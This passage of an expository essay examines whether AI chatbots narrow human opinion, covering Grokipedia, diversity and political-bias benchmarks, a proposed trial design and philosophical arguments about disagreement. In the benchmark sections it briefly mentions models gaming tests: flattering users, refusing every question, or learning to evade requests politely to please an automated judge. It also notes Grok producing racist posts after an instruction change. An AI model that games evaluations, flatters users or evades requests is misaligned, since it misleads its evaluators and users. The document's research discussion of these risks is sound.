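A private company can also publish its model's version of history as a reference work. In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its model Grok. An encyclopedia page is easier to scrutinise than a private chat because critics can all quote the same text. But xAI controls Grok, and Shu and colleagues recall that Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts in 2025 after a change to its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims. When a model writes an encyclopedia, a similar change could affect thousands of articles at once.

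Competition between encyclopedias would prevent everyone from reading the same account, but readers might sort themselves by politics. The Yale estimates suggest that if conservatives read the conservative summaries and liberals read the liberal ones, the gap between their average opinions would be roughly 0.38 points wider on the five-point scale than if both groups read Wikipedia. That is more than three times the shift in average opinion that the default summary caused.

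### Historians' worries and hopes

Nuno Moniz, who led the Notre Dame team, worries most about young people. A 2025 survey found that about a quarter of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, twice the share in 2023. Moniz argues that each new group of students will mix a model's mistakes with what they learn from established sources, and that the longer this continues, the harder it will be to correct. This is plausible, but adults have always believed some errors they learned from schoolbooks, and the Yale recall results suggest that students could also learn more facts.

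A model can also leave out important details without making a factual error. The Cornell University historian Jan Burzlaff asked ChatGPT to summarise the testimony of Holocaust survivors. One of them, Luisa D., was seven when her mother cut her own finger to give her drops of blood to drink. According to Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*, the summary left this out. Every summary omits something, and a human writer with little space might have made the same cut. The danger for collective memory is that many people will read only summaries, and that the details that distinguish one survivor's experience from another's will be the first omitted.

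Some historians also see uses for the technology in their own work. A University of Amsterdam course compared histories written by AI with those of trained historians. The university's *Prompting the Past* (2025) concludes that the historians' work was incomparably more valuable, because it was more original, explained more and had accurate references. But it also expects AI to help researchers analyse large collections of data and find new perspectives on the past. Historians could widen the record by using AI to search archives that few people have had time to read, such as parish registers or the letters of people who never became famous.

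Makhortykh and colleagues mention a more controversial hope, that AI could give a voice to victims of genocide who left no testimony. This might make people care about forgotten victims. But the voice would be invented, and a model that drew on survivors' testimony could make the dead sound like the people whose stories are already known.

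## How could a benchmark measure convergence toward the median answer?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare language models. To show that models move people towards a median answer, a benchmark would have to track users' opinions. Most existing benchmarks score only what the models write. They can test whether different users get similar answers, but not whether users adopt those answers or whether their opinions then become less varied. The main exception is the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, who surveyed people before and after a single conversation.

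### What existing benchmarks measure

#### Variety of answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) sent 1,100 requests to 20 models, ten times each, and counted the different answers to each request. Two answers count as different if someone who had read one would benefit from reading the other, so a story retold with new character names does not count as a new answer. Software sorted the answers and agreed with human judgements on 79% of a sample. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an average of 1.8 different answers out of ten, and GPT-4o gave 2.9. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave 6.7, but many were poor, and it scored only 2.8 out of 10 on a second measure that combines variety with quality.

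Few of these requests concern contested questions. The researchers wrote 100 of them, such as requests to roll an imaginary die or recommend a car. The other 1,000 came from real conversations with ChatGPT.

Counting distinct answers can also mislead when each answer is long. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that post-training seems to reduce variety largely because it removes unhelpful material and combines into one response what used to be spread across several. On NoveltyBench, ten identical answers score 1 out of 10 even if each one contains several views.

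#### Coverage of reasonable positions

Other benchmarks check how many views a single answer includes. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of positions people treat as reasonable in public debate. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of it called OvertonBench.

The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each of them three of 60 questions on subjects such as politics, religion and family. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other participants' statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight models represented their view. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. A model's answer covers a viewpoint if that group gives it an average rating of at least 4. They found six viewpoints on gun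 control, for example, so an answer that covered two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33.

The eight models averaged 0.39, and even their combined answers covered only 0.69 of the viewpoints. In a second version of the score, which gives popular viewpoints more weight, an answer that satisfied only the largest group would have scored 0.52, more than seven of the eight models did. So the models often failed to satisfy even the people with the most common view, which counts against the idea that they simply repeat majority opinion. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups may also be harder to satisfy, because their members disagree about whether an answer represents them.

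Models that other people had judged politically neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41), as one would expect if a bland, centrist answer represents hardly anyone. But the comparison includes only seven models and 15 questions, and with seven models a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about a third of the time.

Users who state their opinion may get narrower answers than these scores imply. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with claims from real crowd discussions. They found that models covered fewer of those claims once the user had revealed a belief.

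A model could also raise its coverage by listing views that nobody holds. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) therefore want researchers to also report validity, the share of a model's listed views that people support. If people hold six views and a model lists those six along with six invented ones, its coverage is 1 but its validity is 0.5.

*POW* (2025) measures the range of political positions a model will express, separately from its default position. Gemini 2.0 Flash covered 67% of the available range and DeepSeek-R1 covered 1%. A wide range mainly helps people who ask for another view.

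#### Match to a population's answers

Surveys provide a third standard. The version of GlobalOpinionQA that *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses contains 2,088 questions from two international surveys and the percentage of people in each country who chose each option. A common score is total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the model's percentages to match the survey's.

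In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4's estimates of how various groups would answer were off by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.25 for people who guessed the same percentages. GPT-4 got its best results when it stated the percentages outright, so the test measures how well it can estimate disagreement, not what it would tell someone who asked for an answer. A model could estimate exactly how views divide in a country and still give everyone there the same opinion.

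A model can also get the overall total right while making large errors about each group, as Wu and Bodhwani show with an invented example. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group favour a policy, and a model swaps the two figures. Its total is exactly right, but its figure for each group is off by 0.6. And if a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0% where people answered 70%, 20% and 10%, its error is only 0.1, although it has left out a view held by one person in ten.

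#### Political even-handedness

AI companies mostly test whether their models treat opposing political views alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair asks for the same kind of help for opposite sides, such as a case for Democratic healthcare policy and one for Republican healthcare policy. Another model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed on 95% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 97%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. However, only 46% of Opus 4.1's answers acknowledged opposing views, the highest figure for any model tested. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that three newer Claude models scored 99% in October 2026. The machine-run site got similar results for two of them using 36 pairs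 of its own.

*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) tests models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded in five ways that range from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. The test penalises a model for stating its own political opinions and for one-sided coverage, among other faults. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is weak evidence about bias in the ones that do.

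*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test that asked chatbots political questions. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 57%. This is compatible with a high score on Anthropic's test, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean one way when a user asks what to think.

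The closest evidence that models give a median political answer comes from Sweden. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that six models wrote about 148,000 texts on 107 issues in the run-up to the country's election. All but Grok usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. For a company worried about bias, that is a reassuring result. But a central answer can reduce the spread of opinion as much as a slanted one. (A model could also land in the middle by siding with the left on some issues and the right on others.)

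A model could get a perfect score on any of these tests and still narrow opinion.

| Type of test | A perfect score | How opinion could still narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of answers | No two answers are alike | Each person moves part of the way towards whichever answer they happened to get |
| Coverage | Every group feels represented | Readers take the balance as a reason to move to the middle |
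| Match to a population | Answers vary exactly as people's do | People average their own view with a stranger's, which brings them closer together |
| Even-handedness | Both sides get equally good help | People who ask without taking a side all read the same summary |

The tests can also err the other way. A model that repeats itself endlessly will not narrow opinion if its readers ignore it.

### Choosing a measure

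Suppose a benchmark surveys people on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", coded as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The first row of the table describes a divided population, and the other rows show how its answers might change.

| Population | Share giving each answer | Variance | Mean distance from the median | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30/15/10/15/30% | 0.169 | 0.375 | 2.20 |
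| Converges on the middle | 10/20/40/20/10% | 0.075 | 0.200 | 2.12 |
| Converges on an extreme | 0/0/0/10/90% | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.47 |
| Splits into two camps | 50/0/0/0/50% | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1.00 |

Entropy measures how hard it is to predict a randomly chosen person's answer. If pᵢ is the share of people who give answer i, entropy in bits is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 2.32 when five answers are equally popular.

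When the population converges on the middle, variance falls by more than half and the mean distance from the median falls by nearly half, but entropy falls by only 3%. Entropy depends on how common each answer is and ignores the order of the answers, so "strongly agree" is no further from "strongly disagree" than from "agree". It barely changes here because the population has one or two popular answers and some less popular ones both before and after it converges. When the population splits into two hostile camps, entropy falls by more than half, so a researcher who relied on it would wrongly report convergence.

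The logarithm is a further problem because, as Wright and colleagues note, halving the number of equally common claims lowers entropy by just one bit, whether there were four claims or four thousand. They undo the logarithm to get the effective number of claims described earlier, which does fall by half. Here the effective number of answers falls from 4.6 to 4.4, so undoing the logarithm solves the problem of scale but not of order.

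Entropy is useful for questions whose answers have no order, such as which country did most to defeat the Nazis. For ordered answers, variance or distance from the median is better. Variance gives extra weight to people at the extremes, so it would fall sharply if a few of them moderated their views. Distance from the median is less sensitive to extreme answers.

A benchmark also has to specify whether it measures distance from the old median or the new one. In the third row, almost everyone ends up at one end of the scale. Their average distance from the new median is tiny, but their average distance from the old median, 0.5, has risen from 0.375 to 0.475. Measuring distance from the old median would make people appear to have moved apart.

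Distance from the model's own answer, m, is just as ambiguous. The average squared distance from m equals

σ² + (μ − m)²,

where σ² is the variance of people's opinions and μ is their mean. On a scale from 0 to 10, suppose people average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and the model answers 7. The average squared distance is 4 + 16 = 20. If everyone moves up by one point, it falls to 4 + 9 = 13, although people disagree with one another exactly as much as before. A benchmark should therefore report the spread and the position of the average separately.

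### A design that follows people

#### 1. Choose the questions

The benchmark should use questions on which specialists are known to disagree. One possible rule is to include a question only if at least two incompatible positions each have the support of at least 15% of surveyed specialists. Free will would qualify, since compatibilism and libertarianism both met that threshold in the PhilPapers Survey. Historians have no comparable survey, so the organisers would have to run one, in several countries because national accounts of the same events differ.

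Researchers often choose questions less formally. *More Is Not More* (2026) used software to filter real ChatGPT conversations for questions that allow several reasonable positions, and the author then picked the final 100. These questions are realistic, but there is no evidence that informed people disagree about them. A benchmark could take its wording from real conversations and its evidence of disagreement from expert surveys, though the surveys would need updating. Hewitt and colleagues, for example, left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last deliberative poll on it.

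A benchmark should pair each contested question with a settled one. For example, historians agree that Germany promised Austria-Hungary unconditional support in July 1914, but they disagree about how much of the blame Germany deserves for the war. Ideally, people would converge on the correct answer to the settled question without converging on a single answer to the contested one.

#### 2. Record a human baseline

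Participants first answer every question without help, on a page that blocks pasted text so that they can't submit a chatbot's opinion as their own. They should resemble the population the benchmark is about. NoveltyBench's human answers, by contrast, came from eight of its own researchers, all at the same institution.

The organisers also need to know how much people narrow one another's opinions, so another group could discuss the questions together or read essays by historians who disagree. If a chatbot narrowed opinion only as much as deliberative polls do, it would be no more homogenising than a well-run discussion.

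#### 3. Assign people at random

Researchers then randomly assign each person to use a chatbot, a search engine or neither. People who choose to use chatbots may already think alike, so comparing them with people who don't would prove little about the chatbots' effect.

Search engines now often place an AI summary above their links. Unless the organisers remove it, the search group is partly a second chatbot group. Some people in the group without help will also consult a chatbot. If a third of them used one as much as the chatbot group did, the measured effect would shrink by about a third. The organisers should ask participants about chatbot use but still count everyone in their original group, since removing rule-breakers would undo the random assignment.

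The chatbot group should use several models, roughly in proportion to their popularity. If everyone used the same model, the trial would show what happens when one company has the whole market.

#### 4. Repeat the sessions over several weeks

Participants might have two sessions a week for six weeks, asking about the topics in their own words and their own language, with the chatbot on its default settings. If each session reduced the standard deviation by 0.5%, which is too little to detect, 12 sessions would reduce it by almost 6%, provided the changes lasted. A second survey a month after the last session would show whether they did.

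The organisers should save the conversations, with permission. They could then measure, in the same people, how similar the chatbot's answers were, how far people moved towards the answers they read, and how much the spread of opinion changed.

People whose first answer was unusually high or low tend to give a more moderate one the second time, even if nothing has happened in between. A researcher who looked only at chatbot users could mistake this for the model's influence. A control group that answers twice without the chatbot shows how large the effect is.

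#### 5. Ask for reasons

Besides giving a rating, participants should explain their answer in a few sentences and say how confident they are. Two people might both answer 5 on German responsibility, one because they have no idea and the other because they think Germany and Russia were equally to blame. Ratings could also stay as varied as before while everyone began to use the same arguments for them.

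Readers who don't know which group a person was in would then count the distinct reasons. They would have to compare equal numbers of people, because a larger group mentions more reasons. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes a test on book reviews that compares models' output with human samples of the same size.

#### 6. Separate change within groups from change between them

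The same fall in total variance can come from a fall in either the variance within groups or the variance between them. Suppose two equally large countries have average opinions of 3 and 7 on a 0–10 scale, and the variance within each is 4. The variance between them is also 4, so the total is 8.

If people in each country lose most of their disagreements with one another, the variance within each country might fall to 1 and the total to 5. The total would also be 5 if the countries became more alike, with their averages moving to 4 and 6, while people within each country disagreed as much as before. The organisers should decide in advance which groups to compare, such as countries, languages or political parties, because a search through dozens of groups would almost certainly find some that had converged by chance.

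### How many people would it take?

It takes more people to detect a change in spread than most changes in an average. For answers that roughly follow a bell curve, the natural logarithm of a standard deviation estimated from n people has a standard error of about 1/√(2n). When researchers compare two groups of n people, the difference has a standard error of about 1/√n. To have an 80% chance of reaching the usual 5% significance threshold, the true difference must be 2.8 times that error. A 5% fall in standard deviation is a difference of 0.0513 in logarithms, so

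n = (2.8 / 0.0513)² ≈ 3,000 people in each group.

Rounding 0.0513 to 0.05 gives about 3,100 people per group. By comparison, 800 people per group would be enough to detect a shift in the average of 0.14 standard deviations, which is how far the default summary moved opinion in the Yale experiment. This may be one reason researchers so often report only averages.

Surveying the same people before and after reduces the number of participants needed, because the first survey shows whether one group already had more varied answers. If r is the correlation between people's first and second answers, the required number is multiplied by about 1 − r⁴.

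| Fall in standard deviation | One survey | Before and after, r = 0.8 | Before and after, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19,200 | 11,400 | 6,600 |
| 5% | 3,000 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 700 | 400 | 240 |

These numbers are per group, so a trial with three groups would need 5,400 people to detect a 5% fall if r is 0.8. If a quarter of the recruits dropped out over the six weeks, the organisers would have to recruit 7,200. The first survey helps much less when opinions are unstable, as they may well be on questions people have never thought about. If r is 0.5, the survey reduces the number of people needed by only 6%.

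Asking each person many questions reduces the number of participants needed far more. If everyone answered 20 questions, and answers to different questions correlated at about 0.2, a study with roughly 260 people per group could detect an average fall of 5%, even without a first survey. A claim about any single question would still need the larger samples.

The trial would need fewer people if answers cluster at the two ends of the scale. With the split in the earlier example (30/15/10/15/30%), about 530 people per group would be enough, instead of 3,000. If most people agree and a few hold extreme views, the trial would need more than 3,000 per group. A standard test of variances can give false alarms in that case because it assumes a bell curve, so the organisers should use a test that doesn't assume one.

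### How the benchmark could mislead

#### False balance

If a benchmark rewarded models only for preserving disagreement, a model could score well by treating whether the Holocaust happened as an open question. Some existing definitions allow this mistake. For example, OvertonBench adopts one that counts an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it, so a popular falsehood could meet the second criterion. OvertonBench's questions are about values, which limits the risk, but a similar benchmark on history would need historians to check its list of positions.

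The settled questions in the trial help for the same reason. A model should lose marks if its users answer these questions less accurately, however varied their opinions remain. Wu and Bodhwani make the related point that a model is right to give concentrated answers to survey questions on which people strongly agree.

#### Models that preserve disagreement by not helping

A chatbot that refused every question would leave the spread of opinion unchanged, as would a fully sycophantic one that repeated each user's views back to them. Both would get excellent but undeserved scores for preserving disagreement.

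The final survey should therefore test what people have learned. It could ask them to name positions other than their own and to write the best argument for a view they reject. People who hold that view could then judge whether the argument is fair. Someone who still disagrees with compatibilism after six weeks but can now explain it has learned something that a flattered user has not.

#### Simulated participants

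If researchers used models in place of thousands of people, the errors would probably be larger than the effect they were looking for. When models imitated philosophers, the standard deviation of their answers was 17–35% too small, while the trial aims to detect a change of 5%.

Models can also give more varied answers than people do. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) gave 43 older models questions from an American census survey. Once the researchers had corrected for the order of the options, the models spread their answers almost evenly across them, with higher entropy than any human population in the comparison. This variety reflects a model's lack of a clear answer rather than disagreement among people.

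In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), repeated runs of a simulated survey gave almost identical totals, but most models' totals were far from the human ones. Repeating a simulation therefore does not show whether its results match human answers.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tried to automate OvertonBench by having Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how each participant would rate an answer. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the same person's ratings of the other seven models was almost as accurate, with an error of 0.70. The researchers report a correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated rankings of the models, but for each comparison they replaced only one model's ratings with predictions and kept the human ratings of the other seven. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human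 ranking is only about 0.26, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rises from seventh place to first. The models' scores were close together, so small errors could change their order, but developers would use such a test to find small differences.

Simulations could still help with cheaper decisions, such as finding confusing questions before the trial begins.

#### Models tuned to the test

Once a benchmark matters to companies, they have a reason to train for it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to train models to include more viewpoints in an answer. The researchers scored these models on OvertonBench's questions using a model as the judge, and changed the judge's instructions to suit this style of answer. They acknowledge that the result cannot directly replace the original score. The models may well have improved, but confirming that more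 people felt represented would require asking human readers.

Training can exploit weaknesses in automated judges. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares its usual judge with GPT-5. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A model trained to score well with that judge could learn to evade requests politely.

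A trial with human participants is harder to exploit, although a company could still train its model to be vague on well-known contested questions. The organisers could keep most questions secret, replace some each year, and test the same chatbot that the public uses. The warning from Hewitt and colleagues against training models to match deliberative polls applies here too, because flattery would be one of the easiest ways for a model to keep the standard deviation constant if a company trained it to do so.

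The remaining problem is that trials are slow. A company may replace its model during a six-week trial, so the results could apply to a chatbot that few people still use. Tests of models' output take hours and can cover every new release. Several trials could show whether any score from these tests, such as coverage, predicts how much users' opinions narrow. If one did, researchers could rely on it between trials.

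## Is convergence a loss?

People who agree can act together more easily, and sometimes they agree because they have found the truth. Anyone who objects to chatbots narrowing opinion therefore has to explain what people lose when their views converge. The usual argument has three premises: disagreement helps people find out what is true, agreement that comes from a shared source does not reflect how strong the reasons for it are, and a position is hard to recover once people stop holding it.

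Sourati and colleagues defend a version of this argument in a 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They warn that relying on a few similar models could reduce the variety of thought that lets groups solve problems and adapt. One of their examples of this variety is that Menominee children in the United States often group animals by ecological relationships, such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by biological category. Schools and books also spread standard ways of thinking, but people have to absorb and apply these for themselves, and adapt them in the process, whereas a chatbot can supply the finished reasoning.

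They also accept that too much variety makes coordination harder, and that a standard language can protect people from prejudice against their dialect. So whether a particular convergence is a loss depends on how well the three premises hold for it.

### Does disagreement help people find the truth?

The classic argument that convergence is a loss comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). An unpopular opinion may be true, or may contain the part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own view, and eventually what the view means. A student who has encountered only compatibilism might be able to recite it without understanding what problem it was meant to solve.

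Mill was arguing against silencing people, though, which chatbots don't do. He also expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improved, and he treated that growth as almost a measure of human well-being. Few people would call it a loss that moral opinion narrowed when respectable defences of slavery disappeared.

But Mill meant truths already tested in argument, and contested questions have not reached that stage. Even for settled truths, he thought the lack of opponents was a loss. He wanted teachers to find a substitute that would make the difficulties of a question as vivid to a student as a real opponent would.

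#### Settling too early

The philosopher Kevin Zollman has shown how a community of reasonable people can agree on the wrong answer because they agree too soon. In his model, scientists choose between two treatments, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist uses whichever looks better, sees how many patients recover, and shares the results with colleagues. An unlucky run of early results can make the better treatment look worse. If all the scientists hear those results at once, they may all abandon the better treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman found that groups whose members each heard from only a few others took longer to agree but were more often right.

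Zollman's later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), applies this to stomach ulcers. Some doctors had long suspected that bacteria caused them. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the early 1980s and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. It was reasonable to believe the 1954 study, but it would have done less harm if more researchers had ignored it.

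Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor objected that limited communication helps only in a narrow range of cases, when the treatments are almost equally good, the studies are small and there are few scientists (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). Otherwise people may as well share everything. Contested questions are presumably hard cases of this kind, since easy ones would have been settled already. Zollman did not want permanent disagreement either, since in his model stubborn scientists who seldom communicate may take far too long to agree.

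A more important limit is that Zollman's scientists produce evidence and most chatbot users don't. If historians stopped reading Serbian archives because none of them thought Serbia was chiefly to blame for the First World War, documents that might change their minds could stay unread. Research would continue as before if a million other people stopped blaming Serbia. The argument therefore applies much more strongly to specialists than to the public, although some of today's pupils will become historians.

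### When individuals gain and the crowd loses

The economist Scott Page, whose work Sourati and colleagues cite, gives a more exact account of how disagreement can help. For any set of numerical guesses,

crowd's squared error = average squared error − variance.

The crowd's error is the distance between its mean guess and the truth. Suppose the true number is 50 and three people guess 30, 60 and 75. Each then moves halfway towards a model's answer of 60.

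| | Guesses | Mean | Average squared error | Variance | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30, 60, 75 | 55 | 375 | 350 | 25 |
| After | 45, 60, 67.5 | 57.5 | 143.75 | 87.5 | 56.25 |

Nobody's guess gets worse, and two of the three improve a good deal, but the crowd's mean moves further from the truth. *The convergence paradox* makes a similar point about creative work, citing a study in which individual texts became more creative while the set became less varied. Homogenisation is a property of a group, so people can't detect it by asking whether a chatbot helped them.

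The example doesn't show that variety itself makes crowds accurate, as Page's identity might suggest. If all three people had moved halfway towards their own average of 55, the variance would have fallen just as far, but the crowd's squared error would have stayed at 25. The crowd did worse because its average was already too high and so was the model's answer of 60. An answer of 40 would have been equally wrong, but it would have reduced the crowd's squared error to 6.25 because the two errors partly cancel. Any answer between 35 and 55 would have reduced the crowd's error.

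The danger is greater in a large crowd whose members judge independently. Suppose 1,000 people make guesses that are right on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Their errors mostly cancel, so the expected squared error of their average is only 0.4. If everyone moves halfway towards a model's answer that is off by 10, that error rises to 25.1, and adding more people barely reduces it because they all share the model's mistake. The model's answer would have to be within about 1.1 of the truth to avoid making this crowd less accurate. Real crowds are less accurate to begin with, because people who read the same newspapers already share mistakes.

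#### Questions without a true number

Page's identity applies only to questions with a true numerical answer. It could apply to estimates of how many soldiers died in a battle, but not to whether people have free will, because the average of compatibilism and its denial is not a position. Answers on the 0–10 scale of German responsibility are numbers, but there may be no fact that makes 7 correct and 6 wrong. Somebody also has to take the average, as a panel of forecasters does. Nobody combines the public's views on free will into a single answer and acts on it.

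For problems whose answer isn't a number, defenders of variety often turn to a simulation that Page published with Lu Hong in 2004. Sourati and colleagues cite it to support the claim that groups of people who reason differently consistently outperform groups of the most able people. The simulated problem-solvers searched for the highest of 2,000 randomly assigned values arranged in a circle. Teams chosen at random beat teams of the best individual searchers, who tended to search in similar ways and get stuck in the same places.

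"Consistently" overstates what Hong and Page's result implies. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem accompanying their simulation has little content because its assumptions nearly guarantee the result. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues (2019) reran the simulation with less random values, so that someone who searched well on one problem would also do well on similar ones. Teams of the best searchers then often won. Historical skill also carries over, since someone who can judge a diplomatic telegram from 1912 can probably judge one from 1914. Hong and Page's work therefore supports having several approaches among people who know the subject much more than it supports having as many opinions as possible.

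### Does agreement follow the reasons?

When a document changes historians' minds and leads them to agree, their agreement depends on what the document says. Agreement that comes from a chatbot can depend on things that have no bearing on the question, such as the language someone asks in or the company's latest instructions to the chatbot.

Sourati and colleagues add that models' answers lean towards the norms of wealthy, English-speaking societies rather than converging on a neutral centre. This can create an illusion of consensus. A reader who sees the same view everywhere may conclude that informed people have settled the matter.

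However, people have always taken most of their beliefs from others. Few people who believe that the Earth goes round the Sun have checked the evidence themselves. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models to writing, print and internet search, which also let people use information that others have accumulated. Someone who learns about Germany's "blank cheque" from a chatbot and blames Germany more as a result has changed their view for a good reason, even though they learned it second-hand. Two readers who both do this will agree more, and neither has made a mistake. Good discussion also narrows the range of opinion, as it did in the deliberative polls, so a narrower range doesn't by itself show that something has gone wrong.

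This reply works well for facts on which experts agree. But experts are divided on contested questions, so a chatbot that gives a single verdict passes on one camp's judgement. If it also gives that camp's reasons, readers who remember them can at least weigh them, and can change their minds if a reason turns out to be false.

#### Should people who disagree move together?

Some philosophers think that disagreement itself is a reason to converge. In an example from David Christensen (2007), two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out in their heads what each diner owes for a meal. One gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has any reason, apart from trust in their own sums, to think that the other made the mistake, so both should become much less confident in their answers. Under Adam Elga's more general equal weight view, people should give the opinion of an epistemic peer as much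 weight as their own. If one philosopher is 90% confident in compatibilism and a peer is 10% confident, each should move to about 50%, even though neither has heard a new argument.

On this view, much of the variety that people want to protect is a kind of stubbornness. Critics have several answers. Thomas Kelly argues that it matters who reasoned correctly, so a person who weighed the evidence well should not move as far as one who weighed it badly. Peter van Inwagen could not explain where David Lewis, whom he greatly respected, had gone wrong about free will, but he kept his own view and was inclined to think that he had some insight he could not put into words. Most philosophers behave in much the same way, though it may sound arrogant.

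The equal weight view may also undermine itself. Many capable philosophers reject it, so its supporters should apparently lose confidence in it. Elga replied in 2010 that a rule about disagreement can consistently make an exception for itself, though some critics find this too convenient. He had already argued that two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about so many related questions that neither has to regard the other as a peer. The same is probably true of many disputes in ethics and politics, so the view may require less convergence on contested questions than it seems to.

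Even if Elga is right, it doesn't follow that people should move towards a chatbot's answer. Elga advises weighing the separate judgements of peers, and a chatbot's opinion is at best one judgement, however many people repeat it. Someone applying this advice to free will would learn more from the PhilPapers percentages than from a chatbot's answer.

People who agree about what is likely can still investigate different things. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that science often does better when researchers divide their efforts among rival theories than when they all pursue the most promising one. A historian could give Russia only a 20% chance of deserving most of the blame for 1914 and still spend a career in Russian archives. If enough people did this, a community could have both Elga's modesty and the variety that Zollman's scientists need. Mill would have been sceptical, since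 he thought students should hear arguments from people who believe them. Researchers may also give up sooner on a theory they think is probably false.

### Can people recover a lost position?

Fritz Fischer's challenge to the comfortable view of how war began in 1914 shows how a minority reading can change a field. In 1951 a committee of French and German historians had agreed that the documents did not show any government deliberately planning a European war. Fischer's *Griff nach der Weltmacht* (1961), published in English as *Germany's Aims in the First World War*, relied on government files that few historians had used, many of them in East German archives. The best known was the September Programme, a September 1914 memorandum from the office of Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. It listed territory to annex and proposed a German-led economic union in central Europe. Fischer argued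 that Germany's leaders had knowingly risked a general war with such aims in mind.

Gerhard Ritter, a senior historian who had helped to write the 1951 agreement, led the opposition. One serious objection was that a list drawn up five weeks into a war can't prove why the war began. In 1964 the West German foreign ministry withdrew the funding for Fischer's planned lecture tour of the United States, and American academics found the money instead. Most historians now reject parts of Fischer's argument. But his critics had to go back to the archives to answer it, and German decisions before and during July 1914 became much harder to excuse.

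The case supports Mill, since a view that was at least partly right had been unwelcome for years. But it also counts against the claim that lost positions are hard to recover, because this one returned despite official hostility. So do the revivals of the bacterial theory of ulcers and of virtue ethics. Virtue ethics had few defenders in English-language philosophy in the early twentieth century. Elizabeth Anscombe's essay *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) helped to revive it, and by the 2020 PhilPapers Survey it was slightly more popular than either of its main rivals.

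In each case, people could return to evidence or arguments that had survived. Virtue ethicists had Aristotle's books, and doctors could examine more stomachs. The idea that Germany was chiefly responsible for the war had never disappeared outside Germany. The Allies had written a version of it into the Treaty of Versailles, and the Italian journalist Luigi Albertini had argued for much of it in the 1940s. People in a country with a narrow consensus could therefore draw on different views from abroad. If people everywhere learned about 1914 from the same few models, there would be fewer such views to draw on, even if opinion within each country stayed as varied as before.

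Recovery can also be slow. The bacterial theory of ulcers took about three decades to return, and patients suffered because of the delay. A chatbot could shorten such delays because it can explain Albertini's argument in seconds. But as with the Sámi perspectives, it would do so mainly for people who already know to ask.

#### Reasons to expect culture to resist

Alberto Acerbi, who studies how culture changes, argues in *Cultural Evolution in the Digital Age* (2019) that people are choosier about whom and what they copy than people worried about new media assume. The book predates chatbots, but if its argument applies to them, we would expect people to give little weight to a model's answer on a subject they care about.

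Machines can also add variety. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), which Acerbi co-wrote, discusses the board game Go, in which programs introduced strategies that people had not considered. But Go players can test a new move by seeing whether it helps them win, and nobody can test a new interpretation of the war that way.

*Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026) investigates reports that some writers avoid words that readers associate with chatbots. This resembles the case in which people shift their views away from a model's answer, giving it a negative weight. But a writer can cut one of these words and keep the chatbot's argument, so avoiding its style may do little to protect opinions from its influence.

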